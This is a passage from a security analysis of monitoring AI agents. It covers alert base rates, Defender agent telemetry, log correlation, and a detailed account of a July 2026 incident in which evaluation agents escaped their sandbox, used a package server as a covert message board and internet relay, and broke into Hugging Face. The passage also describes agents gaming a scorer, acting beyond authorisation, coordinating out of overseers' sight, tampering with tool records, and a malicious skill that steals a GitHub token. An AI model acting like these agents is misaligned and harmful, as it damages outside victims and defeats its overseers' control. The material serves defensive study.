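Intezer sells automated alert triage, so it benefits when companies have many false alerts. Fishbein doesn't say how many companies the data covers or how often a second analyst checked the classification. Intezer's system closed 81.7 percent of the AI-related alerts automatically and passed 5.4 percent to a human. If it had misclassified a hijacked agent's activity as a busy developer's, the alert would be counted as noise, and the published figures would not show the error.

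*Fake AI, real malware* covers a year of Sophos's managed-detection cases. Analysts had tagged 86 cases as involving AI, and 34 of them, or 40 percent, were real attacks. Another 25 were harmless developer tools, and the rest mentioned AI only in passing. The share of real attacks is much higher than Intezer's 0.02 percent, probably largely because Intezer counted raw alerts, while Sophos counted cases that had already gone to analysts. Nearly all of Sophos's real cases involved fake AI software or other misuse of AI brands, the same kind of attack that Intezer found. Sophos did not confirm any intrusion that an agent had run with little human involvement.

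### Why an accurate rule is mostly wrong

When attacks are this rare, even a good rule raises mostly false alarms. Bayes' rule gives the share of alerts that are real:

P(attack | alert) = P(alert | attack) × P(attack) / P(alert)

Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a year and attackers hijack 10 of them. A rule that detects 90 percent of the hijacked sessions and flags 1 percent of the harmless ones would raise 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in 1,100 would be real.

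A rule that detected all 10 attacks would hardly change this, because the 10,000 false alerts would remain. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 110,000. Few rules based on a single kind of event could achieve that rate.

Combining two kinds of evidence is more promising. Suppose the company raises an alert only if the agent's machine also sends data to an address it has never contacted before. Assume this happens in half of the hijacked sessions that the first rule flags, but in only 1 in 1,000 of the harmless ones.

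| | Hijacked sessions | Harmless sessions | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 999,990 | |
| First rule alone | 9 | About 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Both conditions | 4.5 on average | About 10 | 31% |

An analyst can easily read 15 alerts a year, but the company now misses more than half of the attacks, including any that send the stolen data to a familiar address such as GitHub. The company also has to know that the file access and the upload belong to the same session.

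False alerts also lead analysts to miss true ones. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that large companies face 3,000 or more alerts a day and that many of these companies leave nearly half uninvestigated. *Introducing the Funnel of Fidelity* (SpecterOps, 2019) says that tired analysts commonly mark malicious activity as a false positive. The 90 percent in the calculation is therefore an upper limit on what the company would catch.

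### What Microsoft Defender receives from agents

Some products now collect agent records and ordinary security logs in one place. Microsoft Defender XDR, a widely used example, combines data from machines, accounts and cloud services, and receives agent data through Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents. Scalzi's *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (2026) lists the agents that Defender XDR covers. LevelBlue's *Monitoring Agents and SaaS AI Platforms with Microsoft Agent 365* adds results from a lab installation. The table combines their findings with Microsoft's documentation.

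| Agent | What Defender receives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Built with Microsoft's own tools (Copilot Studio, Foundry, Agent Builder) | Model calls, tool calls and the user behind them | Everything, until the company has a licence and connects the data feeds |
| Custom agent on other software | The same, if its developers add Microsoft's toolkit | Everything from agents without the toolkit |
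| Claude Code, Codex CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and the GitHub Copilot app on Windows | Prompts, planned tool calls and tool responses | Reasoning, and what a script does during a call |
| Other local agents | An inventory entry for supported ones, and network requests if the company turns on inspection | The checks on prompts and tool calls |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot and Security Copilot | Nothing through Agent 365; a separate audit log has their activity | Agent threat detection |
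| Personal ChatGPT or Claude account in a browser | User, machine, address and amount of data | The text of prompts and answers |

For agents in the first two rows, the data goes into `CloudAppEvents`, a table that analysts can search. In LevelBlue's lab, Microsoft's service accepted agent data for days, but none of it reached the table because one of two connectors was switched off. The service reports success even when it discards all the data, so LevelBlue advises companies to check that the table contains rows.

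For local agents, Defender uses hooks, the points where a harness lets another program inspect its work. Microsoft says Defender runs a quick check at each hook and does not continuously monitor the agent's process. If an agent runs `setup.sh`, Defender can check the command beforehand and the printed output afterwards, but it relies on its ordinary host sensor to detect any theft while the script is running. Scalzi found this hook-based protection only in Defender's beta channel in November 2026, although a Microsoft announcement describes it as generally available on Windows.

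In June 2026, Microsoft reported that Defender could discover more than 20 kinds of local agent, but inspection started with two. The inventory lists each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent, so if one user runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one device, it appears as a single entry.

An administrator has to turn on the collection of prompt excerpts, and the default rule for real-time protection only records threats. Microsoft says that on July 1, 2026, companies without an Agent 365 licence lost Defender's security features for agents built in Copilot Studio and Foundry.

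### Identifiers that connect the records

An organisation can have all its logs in one product and still be unable to trace what led to an agent's action. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, by Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, describes this problem at Datadog, which sells monitoring software and runs its own agents. Datadog's application logs could contain an agent's final call to a service without the prompt, document or tool result that had led to it, so an analyst could see that an agent had requested a customer's record, but not why.

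The agent's own record can also be incomplete in a way that makes a successful attack look like a failed one. Datadog's researchers tested a malicious skill for Claude Code. A skill is a file of instructions that the agent loads for a certain kind of task. This one contained a command that read the user's GitHub token and sent it to the attacker while the harness was still preparing the text for the model. The model then refused to follow the skill. A monitor that read only prompts and responses would have recorded a successful refusal, even though the attacker already had the token.

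To connect the records, an analyst needs identifiers that appear in more than one of them. Four are especially useful.

| Identifier | What it connects | When the connection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Prompts, retrieved text, tool calls and tool outputs | The host and cloud logs do not contain it |
| Process tree, with the machine's name | A tool call and the programs that descend from it | A scheduler starts the program later, or the harness does not log its process number |
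| Agent identity | An agent's actions and the sign-ins and cloud requests made in its name | The agent works under a developer's account |
| Credential | The issue or theft of a key and later requests that use it | Many people and programs share the key |

To link two logs without guessing, an analyst needs at least one record that contains identifiers from both. If the harness logs its session number together with its process number and machine name, the analyst can trace a prompt to a file access. If the system that issues keys logs which session received each key, the analyst can continue the trace into cloud logs. Without these shared fields, a tool has to guess which records belong together, as AgentSight does from process ancestry, timing and content.

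In the build example, the last join fails because the cloud log attributes the 16:31 request to `maria`, whose key was stolen. If the agent had used a temporary key issued only for that session, the key's identifier would have linked the request to the session in which the theft took place. Levine and colleagues recommend recording three parties for each action: the person or service that started the work, the agent that requested the action, and the account that the receiving service authenticated.

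Microsoft gives each managed agent a separate entry in the account directory of the organisation that runs it, so a security team can restrict the agent without locking out the employee who uses it. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents since May 2026. The company is extending this system to agents built on other companies' platforms, including those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

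Analysts can still misread shared fields. In `CloudAppEvents`, `AgentId` identifies the agent that made a call, and `TargetAgentId` identifies the agent that received it. When a person starts an agent, `AgentId` contains only zeros, so LevelBlue warns that a search on `AgentId` alone misses all of these runs.

Even perfectly joined records would produce leads more often than proof. One of Datadog's detections matches sessions that contain both a prompt that appears to request data theft and sensitive data in a tool's output. Levine and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the data left the company. Proving that requires another record, such as a network connection or an answer that contained the data.

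All of this applies to agents that the defender runs. The victim of an attack such as the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face has no session number or agent identity to search for. Elastic has also published detection research for that intrusion.

### Alerting on outcomes or trusting approved tools

A company that has approved Claude Code could suppress all alerts on processes descended from it to reduce the number of false alarms. Fishbein found that the genuine, signed installer for Claude's desktop app triggered a rule titled "Ransomware Operations detected" at several customers. Elastic describes a command that prints Claude Code's access token from the Mac keychain, which looks like theft but is documented product behaviour.

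But a hijacked copy of Claude Code has the same name, signature and child processes as any other copy, so the tool's identity can't be used to tell hijacked sessions from harmless ones. In the calculation above, a blanket exception for the tool would remove all 9 true alerts along with the 10,000 false ones.

Elastic recommends alerting on outcomes that would be dangerous whoever caused them, such as a tunnel to the internet or a program that restarts itself after a reboot. It bases this on a case from July 23, 2026, in which Claude Code was running on a developer's Mac with options that reduce permission prompts. Shells running under Claude Code logged in to a web application through a free tunnelling service, opened another tunnel to a program on the Mac, and installed background jobs to keep the tunnels running. One job checked every 60 seconds.

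No single rule covered the whole sequence, and Elastic could not determine whether a developer was managing a private dashboard remotely or something worse was happening. Either way, the Mac was exposing a local application to the internet, so the alert was worth an analyst's time. Suppressing alerts for activity under Claude Code would have hidden the exposure.

Outcome alerts can produce false positives, because developers also open tunnels and install background jobs for legitimate reasons. They also tend to come late, so an alert on a tunnel arrives after the tunnel exists. The exception is when the sensor blocks the action, as Sophos did when Cursor tried to write a script into the Windows startup folder.

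On balance, the evidence favours alerting on outcomes and making exceptions only for specific behaviour. A company can safely ignore ransomware alerts from an installer whose signature it has checked, and use ordinary child processes as context for other alerts, as Elastic does. It can make both exceptions and still alert on a copy of the entire keychain. Fishbein's advice is compatible with this, since she wants companies to tune noisy rules partly so that analysts notice the tunnel and the keychain copy.

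She also recommends running agents in a container or virtual machine that holds only the credentials they need. This limits the damage from a hijacking and could also make the alerts more informative. On a developer's own machine, agents have many legitimate reasons to open a credential file. In a container set up without one, it is unusual for an agent to search for cloud keys, so a rule that covers such searches should raise far fewer false alarms.

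## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion in the operator's records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, a model must exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Some of the tasks are probably impossible, and many agents that got stuck on them looked for a way to cheat.

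OpenAI operated the agents, and they also broke into its own research systems, so it was in a position to hold records from all four layers. But it did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until July 20, a week after the attack ended.

### A package server as message board and exit

The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access. Agents installed software by downloading packages from Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran internally. Artifactory could reach the internet, and many agents logged in to it with the same credential.

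OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how agents came to misuse this server. On May 12, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. The shared credential allowed them to write files, so they were exchanging messages through the server before anyone had broken into it.

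The table lists the main later steps inside OpenAI. OpenAI does not use ATT&CK labels, so the techniques are the closest matches by definition.

| Date | What the agents did | Closest ATT&CK technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet by having Artifactory fetch pages for them | Proxy | Command and Control |
| June 26 | Exploited a flaw in Artifactory to become administrators | Exploitation for Privilege Escalation | Privilege Escalation |
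| June 26–29 | Created administrator accounts and installed plugins that run commands | Create Account; Server Software Component | Persistence |
| By June 27 | Swept the research network for open ports | Network Service Discovery | Discovery |
| July 8 | Reached the internet through Artifactory again, after OpenAI had rebuilt it | Proxy | Command and Control |
| July 9 | Took control of the virtual machine around a sandbox | Escape to Host | Privilege Escalation |
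| From July 9 | Replaced a trusted program image in Artifactory's cache | Implant Internal Image | Persistence |
| July 13 | Stole Artifactory's signing key and forged an administrator credential | Private Keys; Forge Web Credentials | Credential Access |
| July 19 | Read 956 stored secrets and took over a Kubernetes cluster | Cloud Secrets Management Stores; Escape to Host | Credential Access, Privilege Escalation |

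An internal research model accounted for most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for a smaller part. Between July 11 and 13, agents used their internet access to attack Hugging Face.

The predicted map rates network controls as good at Command and Control, but the agents' traffic crossed the network as requests from Artifactory, a server used to fetch things from the internet. On July 9, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked a direct connection from an agent that had taken over its virtual machine. The agent then reached the internet through Artifactory.

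### Four signals in eight weeks

OpenAI received at least four internal signals between late May and July 19.

| Date | Signal | Layer | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Not stated | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident still did not know about the message board |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about a port sweep in the research environment | Network or host sensor | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
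| July 5 | An alert followed the collapse of Artifactory under heavy agent activity | Availability monitoring, then Artifactory's own accounts and settings | Responders found an administrator-level break-in, revoked credentials, blocked the flaw and rebuilt the server; evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related requests under Artifactory's roles | Control-plane log | Responders investigated and began stopping ExploitGym runs the same day |

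The layers are partly inferred, because OpenAI names only a "cybersecurity monitoring tool" for the alerts of June 27 and July 19, and a port sweep could show up in either network or host data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report is almost all text and contains no code, unlike Hugging Face's, which includes evidence from its systems. Outsiders therefore can't check which sensor produced which alert.

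The June 27 alert is the hardest to explain as a monitoring failure. The tool flagged the port sweep as suspicious, and the responders then concluded, essentially correctly, that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. The failure was in the decision that followed. OpenAI doesn't explain that decision, but the setting may have played a part, because ExploitGym is a hacking test and staff would expect its agents to behave like hackers.

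On July 5, the responders treated the problem as a server flaw and fixed that flaw. Three early attempts by agents to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, but agents found another way out about 35 hours later. Rebuilding the server had erased the old messages, but the agents still tended to look for each other, and they had a new message board by the afternoon of July 8.

The delay from renewed internet access to the last alert follows from OpenAI's timeline:

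July 8, 00:06 UTC → July 19, 12:03 UTC = 11 days, 11 hours and 57 minutes

The July 19 alert came almost 54 days after the first internet access through Artifactory, on May 26, and nearly eight days after agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server. It concerned a separate break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, not the Hugging Face attack. If the agents had not broken into OpenAI's systems after attacking Hugging Face, this alert would presumably never have occurred.

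Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read the 956 secrets and gained full control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) notes that the secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security tool. OpenAI does not report that agents used them against the tool, but an intruder with such credentials may be able to interfere with the host record.

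OpenAI's two accounts of these weeks differ slightly. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have".

### How stolen credentials joined two investigations

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an intruder had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. For three days, the two companies investigated parts of the same incident without knowing it.

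Credentials linked the July 19 alert to the Hugging Face intrusion. While following up the alert, OpenAI's responders found that agents had used somebody's account at an outside storage service to keep stolen material. The files they preserved from this account included credentials for Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI passed these on so that Hugging Face could rotate them (replace them so that the old ones stop working). Hugging Face answered that it had already rotated two of them while responding to its own intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs this exchange from an OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference.

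A credential is a strong identifier because two organisations are very unlikely to hold the same secret string by chance. OpenAI's copy showed what its agents had collected, and Hugging Face's records showed which credentials its intruder had taken. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account, which made a coincidence even less likely.

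The credential linked the two companies because it was taken from one company's systems and appeared in the other's. This link was available only after the theft had succeeded.

### Why no monitor was reading these agents

OpenAI had agent-level controls that might have detected the behaviour earlier, but they were not running on these evaluations.

- Safety classifiers, which block dangerous hacking requests in OpenAI's products, were off on purpose. OpenAI wanted to measure the most that its models could do, and a classifier that blocked their attempts would have lowered the scores.
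- Auto-review, the tool-call reviewer in Codex, was not part of the evaluation environment.
- Chain-of-thought monitors ran on many of OpenAI's large training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations in this incident.

The argument about scores explains the missing classifiers, and it could also explain the missing reviewer, since auto-review can stop an action. It does not explain the missing chain-of-thought monitor, because a monitor that only alerts staff doesn't change the model's score. OpenAI gives no technical reason for that gap, and says only that its monitoring had concentrated on coding agents rather than research workloads.

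OpenAI also doesn't say whether it monitored the training runs of May and June, in which the first message board arose. If it did, a monitor either missed the behaviour or flagged it without effect. If it didn't, the coverage gap extended beyond the July evaluations.

### What the agents' records contained

OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The evaluations had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never found the board or never used it. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began,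 over 90 percent quickly joined it.

The agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked. They had already found a way to calculate the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents could have passed days earlier.

The agents reasoned so openly that the operator could have learned of the attack from their reasoning, which is the most important finding for monitoring. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that agents often knew they were acting outside their task, and that ethical doubts rarely stopped them. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

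This openness may not last, because a model that expected consequences for what it wrote might write less. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why the agents seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning. One possibility they raise is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought.

Some agents also acted on instructions from other agents, which makes it harder to distinguish straying from hijacking. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because its task did not permit harm to outside systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent took this as authorisation. A monitor would have to read that message, which reached the paused agent in a tool output, to understand why the agent changed its decision.

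Artifactory also held a record of the agents' activity. OpenAI's copy of the part of the cache that served as the message board contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million started with the two letters that agents used to mark messages. On a first inspection, Wijk and colleagues judged that fewer than 5 percent of the rest looked like ordinary use of a package server. Even a crude check for strange names or sudden growth in the server's contents might have detected the activity.

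### The limits of the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days and accepted no payment apart from free use of its models. They read about 1,300 transcripts, including the raw reasoning. By tracing a sample of messages back to their senders, they estimated that their data contained just over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board from July 7 to 13. The data are a good basis for describing the message board but a poor one for estimating how common such behaviour is, because OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion or of contact with the board.

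OpenAI set the dates and could remove confidential information, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could not query the main model involved. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol agents did much of the analysis. The agents made errors, and the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deception by the agents but say they could not rule it out.

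The transcripts may be a weak point. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale tampering with tool records in about 7 percent of them, but OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see.

The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its response or the break-in of July 19. So the most detailed independent account of the incident does not test OpenAI's claims about what its monitors would have caught.

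### Would the tool-call reviewer have flagged the attack?

After the incident, OpenAI ran auto-review on recorded runs. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The companion post describes the number flagged less precisely, as "a multitude".

The claim is plausible because Codex's reviewer did much better in outside tests when the rule was explicit, and ExploitGym's instructions explicitly required an agent to use one specified flaw. Breaking into another company with leaked credentials is also a clear violation.

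But OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it tested, how it chose them, or who decided which actions were dangerous. All the runs came from the incident, so the test gives no false-alarm rate.

False alarms matter more than usual here because the assigned work was itself hacking. OpenAI says its production classifiers would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers as unsafe, and presents this as evidence that its safeguards work. But those classifiers would apparently have flagged agents doing exactly what the test asked. A security team needs to tell attacks on the assigned program from attacks on anything else, and OpenAI's August publications don't report how well either control does this.

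Auto-review also might not have received some of the relevant tool calls. In normal use, it receives only calls that need elevated permissions. OpenAI had deliberately given these agents access to Artifactory, and they could post on the second message board just by creating a directory there, which may not have needed elevated permissions. If the retrospective test passed every tool call to the reviewer, it tested whether the reviewer could recognize harmful calls but assumed it would have received them.

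With so many agents running, even a weak reviewer would probably have raised some true alerts, but it could also have raised many false ones. If a reviewer had a 1 percent chance of flagging each of the 700 attacking agents, and its misses were independent, the chance of at least one alert would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or 99.9 percent. The misses would not have been independent, since nearly all the agents ran on one model and many reasoned alike, but the reviewer would still have had many chances to catch the attack. If it also flagged 1 percent of 30,000 agents that were doing nothing wrong, staff would receive about 7 true alerts and 300 false ones. After the decision of June 27, it is unclear whether they would have acted on the true ones.

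### Would the reasoning monitor have raised the alarm in time?

OpenAI also claims that if the chain-of-thought monitor it had deployed by late August had been running in July, the monitor would have detected the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI's use of hindsight considerably weakens this claim. OpenAI states that for its retrospective reviews it improved the monitor's ability to find the behaviours in the incident, "using the hindsight of our investigation". It doesn't say whether the deployed monitor includes these improvements, but it presumably does. A monitor tuned on an incident should do well on that incident, as ActPlane's revised rules did on their own test. The result suggests that OpenAI could detect a repetition, but it is much weaker evidence of how the monitor that existed in July would have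 done, or how the current one would handle an unfamiliar kind of escape.

"More than a day" also leaves room for a good deal of harm. The times below come from OpenAI's timeline.

| Event | Time (UTC) | Before Hugging Face first leaked data |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory | July 8, 00:06 | 3 days, 5 hours |
| Agents run code in an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, hosts there | July 9, 08:30 | 1 day, 20 hours |
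| Agents upload files to the outside storage service with leaked credentials | July 9, 18:59 | 1 day, 10 hours |
| A Hugging Face server returns internal data to an agent | July 11, 04:38 | |

OpenAI doesn't give the exact time of the hypothetical alert. An alert 25 hours before the breach would fit its claim, but by then agents had already broken into the Modal customer's application and misused somebody's storage account. Protecting those two victims would have required an alert closer to the first internet access.

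Someone would also have had to respond to the page. On July 19, more than five hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. A day's warning would have been enough for Hugging Face at that speed, but it would have made no difference if the response had been another decision like the one on June 27.

As with the reviewer, OpenAI's August publications don't include how often the monitor would have paged staff about harmless runs. Hundreds of agents wrote about a shared message board and an attack on an outside company over several days, often in plain terms. This independent evidence supports the weaker claim that some monitor reading the agents' reasoning would very probably have flagged part of it before July 19. The exact lead time also remains unverified.

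### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's changes cover all four layers.

| Layer | Problem in the incident | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Host sensor | Agents gained full control of machines beneath their sandboxes | More sensors for unusual activity and privilege escalation; high-risk code must run in isolated virtual machines |
| Network control | Agents used an approved server as a relay | A short list of approved destinations, two separate layers of isolation, and detection of intrusions, data theft and unusual traffic volumes |
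| Control-plane log | The decisive alert came only on July 19 | The same basic monitoring of identity, network and control-plane activity in every research environment |
| Agent-level monitor | Nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning | Chain-of-thought monitoring of training and evaluations in which capable models use tools |

The network changes address the relay most directly. High-risk workloads are no longer allowed to reach the internet, even through another service, except for a controlled cache that some of them need. OpenAI is also adding decoys. Like honeypots, these should produce few false alarms even in a hacking test, as long as the test gives agents no reason to go near them.

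The new rule on reasoning applies to all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra-class models, which OpenAI was then preparing for release, it also covers every other use with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had announced wider monitoring on August 18, citing the incident and early evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI said the monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead, as reported in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

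OpenAI has also changed what happens after an alert, which is where the June 27 response went wrong. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, whereas in June the run continued unless someone decided to stop it. OpenAI is building tools to halt all runs of a given evaluation at once, and wants the system to eventually shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

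*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that in late September OpenAI disclosed another case of agents reaching the internet without permission, the first since it took preventive measures. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that by then the company was monitoring all training runs.

In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a stricter approach. The company now builds offline environments for training and has its strongest models attack the environments' boundaries. Those models looked for the kinds of weakness the agents had exploited in the summer, including new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

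The monitor has also changed. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), it now starts with activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. The later layers are a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits it on current internal traffic. Tests on recorded incidents have the same hindsight problem as the August claims. The audits could be more informative, because ordinary traffic reveals a monitor's false alarms and may include behaviour that nobody tuned it to find.

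## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion in the victim's records

While OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face could not read their prompts or reasoning and did not know who was running them. It had only its own logs until its responders recovered a log of the agents' commands from a machine outside the company.

The victim's main account is Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline released on July 27. In passages quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company reports recovering about 17,600 attacker actions, in about 6,280 clusters. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13, but the agents spent only about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the actions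 down by day.

| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, July 9 | 3,779 | Escape from OpenAI's test environment, setting up command and control |
| Friday, July 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday, July 11 | 7,677 | Break-in at Hugging Face, spread through Kubernetes |
| Sunday, July 12 | 3,892 | Use of stolen credentials, access to source code |
| Monday, July 13 | 1,130 | Data theft, persistence, cleanup |

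Hugging Face matched these actions mainly to logs from its data-processing machines, its API and its Kubernetes pods. (A pod is a small unit in which Kubernetes runs a program, and a node is one of the machines in a cluster.) A published action doesn't always come with the log that recorded it, so the layer given for each stage below is mostly based on the type of action.

### Initial access and execution through a dataset

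Hugging Face lets users upload datasets, and worker programs in its production cluster process them so that visitors can preview the first rows. Each dataset can include a configuration that specifies where its data is located. The agents attacked the part of the worker programs that reads this configuration.

The agents first tried to make a worker request credentials from the cloud's metadata service, an internal address where a cloud machine can look up information about itself. An allowlist of web addresses blocked the request. The agents then uploaded a dataset whose configuration pointed to files on the worker. At 04:38 UTC on July 11, a worker read its own settings, which included passwords and access tokens, and returned them as if they were rows of data. The allowlist didn't block this because it checked web addresses, not local files.

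Ordinary sensors had very little to detect at this step because the worker started no new process and contacted no unusual address. A host sensor that records every file access could have recorded the read, but workers read files as part of normal operation. The clearest traces were probably the dataset itself and the API request for its first rows. Both are application records, which fall outside the usual three layers.

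Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) described both entry routes as code execution, which the later timeline corrected. A defender who wrote a detection rule from the earlier account would have looked for code running on the worker and missed the theft of the first credentials.

The agents' code ran eleven and a half hours later, at 16:07. The agents had put a template expression in a configuration field that should have held a number, and the worker ran their code when it evaluated the expression. Host sensors are more useful from this point, because each shell command starts a process under the worker. But code that stays inside the worker's Python process doesn't start a new one, and Elastic points out that any resulting activity appears under the worker's legitimate account.

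### Credential access, privilege escalation and lateral movement

The agents read the worker's Kubernetes token from a file, which a host sensor can record. They also obtained the node's temporary cloud credentials from the metadata service, this time from inside the worker. They read secrets stored in Kubernetes through its API, so those requests should appear in the control-plane log. One of these secrets exposed 136 keys, according to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, a summary of the timeline from the security company SecureLayer7.

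The agents escalated their privileges by using the permissions of a storage driver that could create pods anywhere in the cluster. No policy rejected privileged pods, so the agents created one with a node's whole file system mounted and became root on that node. The control-plane log should contain the pod's creation, and a host sensor on the node could record what the pod then did.

The accounts differ on details. Hatagale and noze report root access on eleven nodes, while OpenAI confirms only "at least one". Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) puts the time from first foothold to root at 4 hours and 53 minutes. noze dates the privileged pod to 19:53, which would place the first foothold at 15:00, about an hour before the first command OpenAI could confirm.

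The agents' largest gain in access came from a configuration mistake. Hugging Face used a connector to manage access to its clusters, and had given it a single credential that worked on several of them and belonged to the most powerful Kubernetes administrator group. The agents found this credential among the stolen secrets. Hatagale reports that they then gained administrator access to two clusters within one second. OpenAI describes a list of about 54 Kubernetes destinations that the agents could access with the credential.

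According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 workers and went from a single worker to administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. noze dates the administrator access to 22:43, six and a half hours after the first command. OpenAI's figure is probably longer because it also covers the creation of privileged pods in other clusters early on July 12.

The agents also stole a key to Hugging Face's corporate VPN and used it to connect the outside machine to the internal network. Hatagale counts 181 VPN enrolments during the campaign. They also stole a signing key, with which they could create identity tokens with valid signatures.

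The predicted map rates network controls as good at detecting Lateral Movement and control-plane logs as only partial, but in this intrusion the order was probably reversed. The agents moved mostly by making authenticated requests to Kubernetes, cloud and VPN systems, which log them. But the log entries for forged and genuine tokens look alike, differing mainly in where the request comes from. Hugging Face has since added tools that flag tokens used from unexpected places.

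### Command and control and data theft over public websites

The agents used public services for command and control instead of setting up their own server. A script they installed on the compromised workers fetched a file of commands every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face and uploaded the results to the same dataset. They also used pastebins and more than 100 single-use addresses at a public service that records web requests. If a defender closed one channel, the agents could switch to another.

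All of this crossed the network, so network monitoring could in principle see it, as the predicted map suggests, but it was hard to recognize as an attack. noze observes that traffic to well-known public services doesn't trigger alarms based on a site's reputation, and some of this traffic went from Hugging Face's workers to Hugging Face's own website. The timing might have been easier to spot, since a script that checks for orders every five seconds makes 17,280 requests a day. According to Hatagale, the agents sent results over raw network connections to avoid logging by software libraries, but a record of network flows would still include those connections.

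Data theft accounted for 56 of the recovered actions, or 0.3 percent. In one case OpenAI describes, agents took a 16 MB archive of benchmark material, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded the parts to a public dataset. They also downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was a set of benchmark solutions in five datasets.

Network records were more useful for showing that data had not left the network. The agents had read an internal database, but noze reports that flow logs ruled out bulk extraction from it. Flow records don't contain the transferred data, but their byte counts can put an upper bound on how much an intruder took.

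### Which controls blocked something

Several controls did stop individual actions. The table combines the accounts from OpenAI, Elastic, Hatagale and noze with ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), another summary of the timeline.

| Control | What it blocked | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of web addresses in the dataset loader | Requests to the cloud's metadata service | The agents had the worker read local files |
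| Kubernetes permissions | One agent's attempts to read secrets and list resources widely | Other agents succeeded with other credentials |
| Limits on outbound traffic | Some direct connections | The agents used an open proxy hosted on Hugging Face |
| Network protection around code repositories | Access from outside the company | The agents joined the VPN with a stolen key |
| Cloud permissions | Attempts to make real changes to cloud resources | The changes did not happen |
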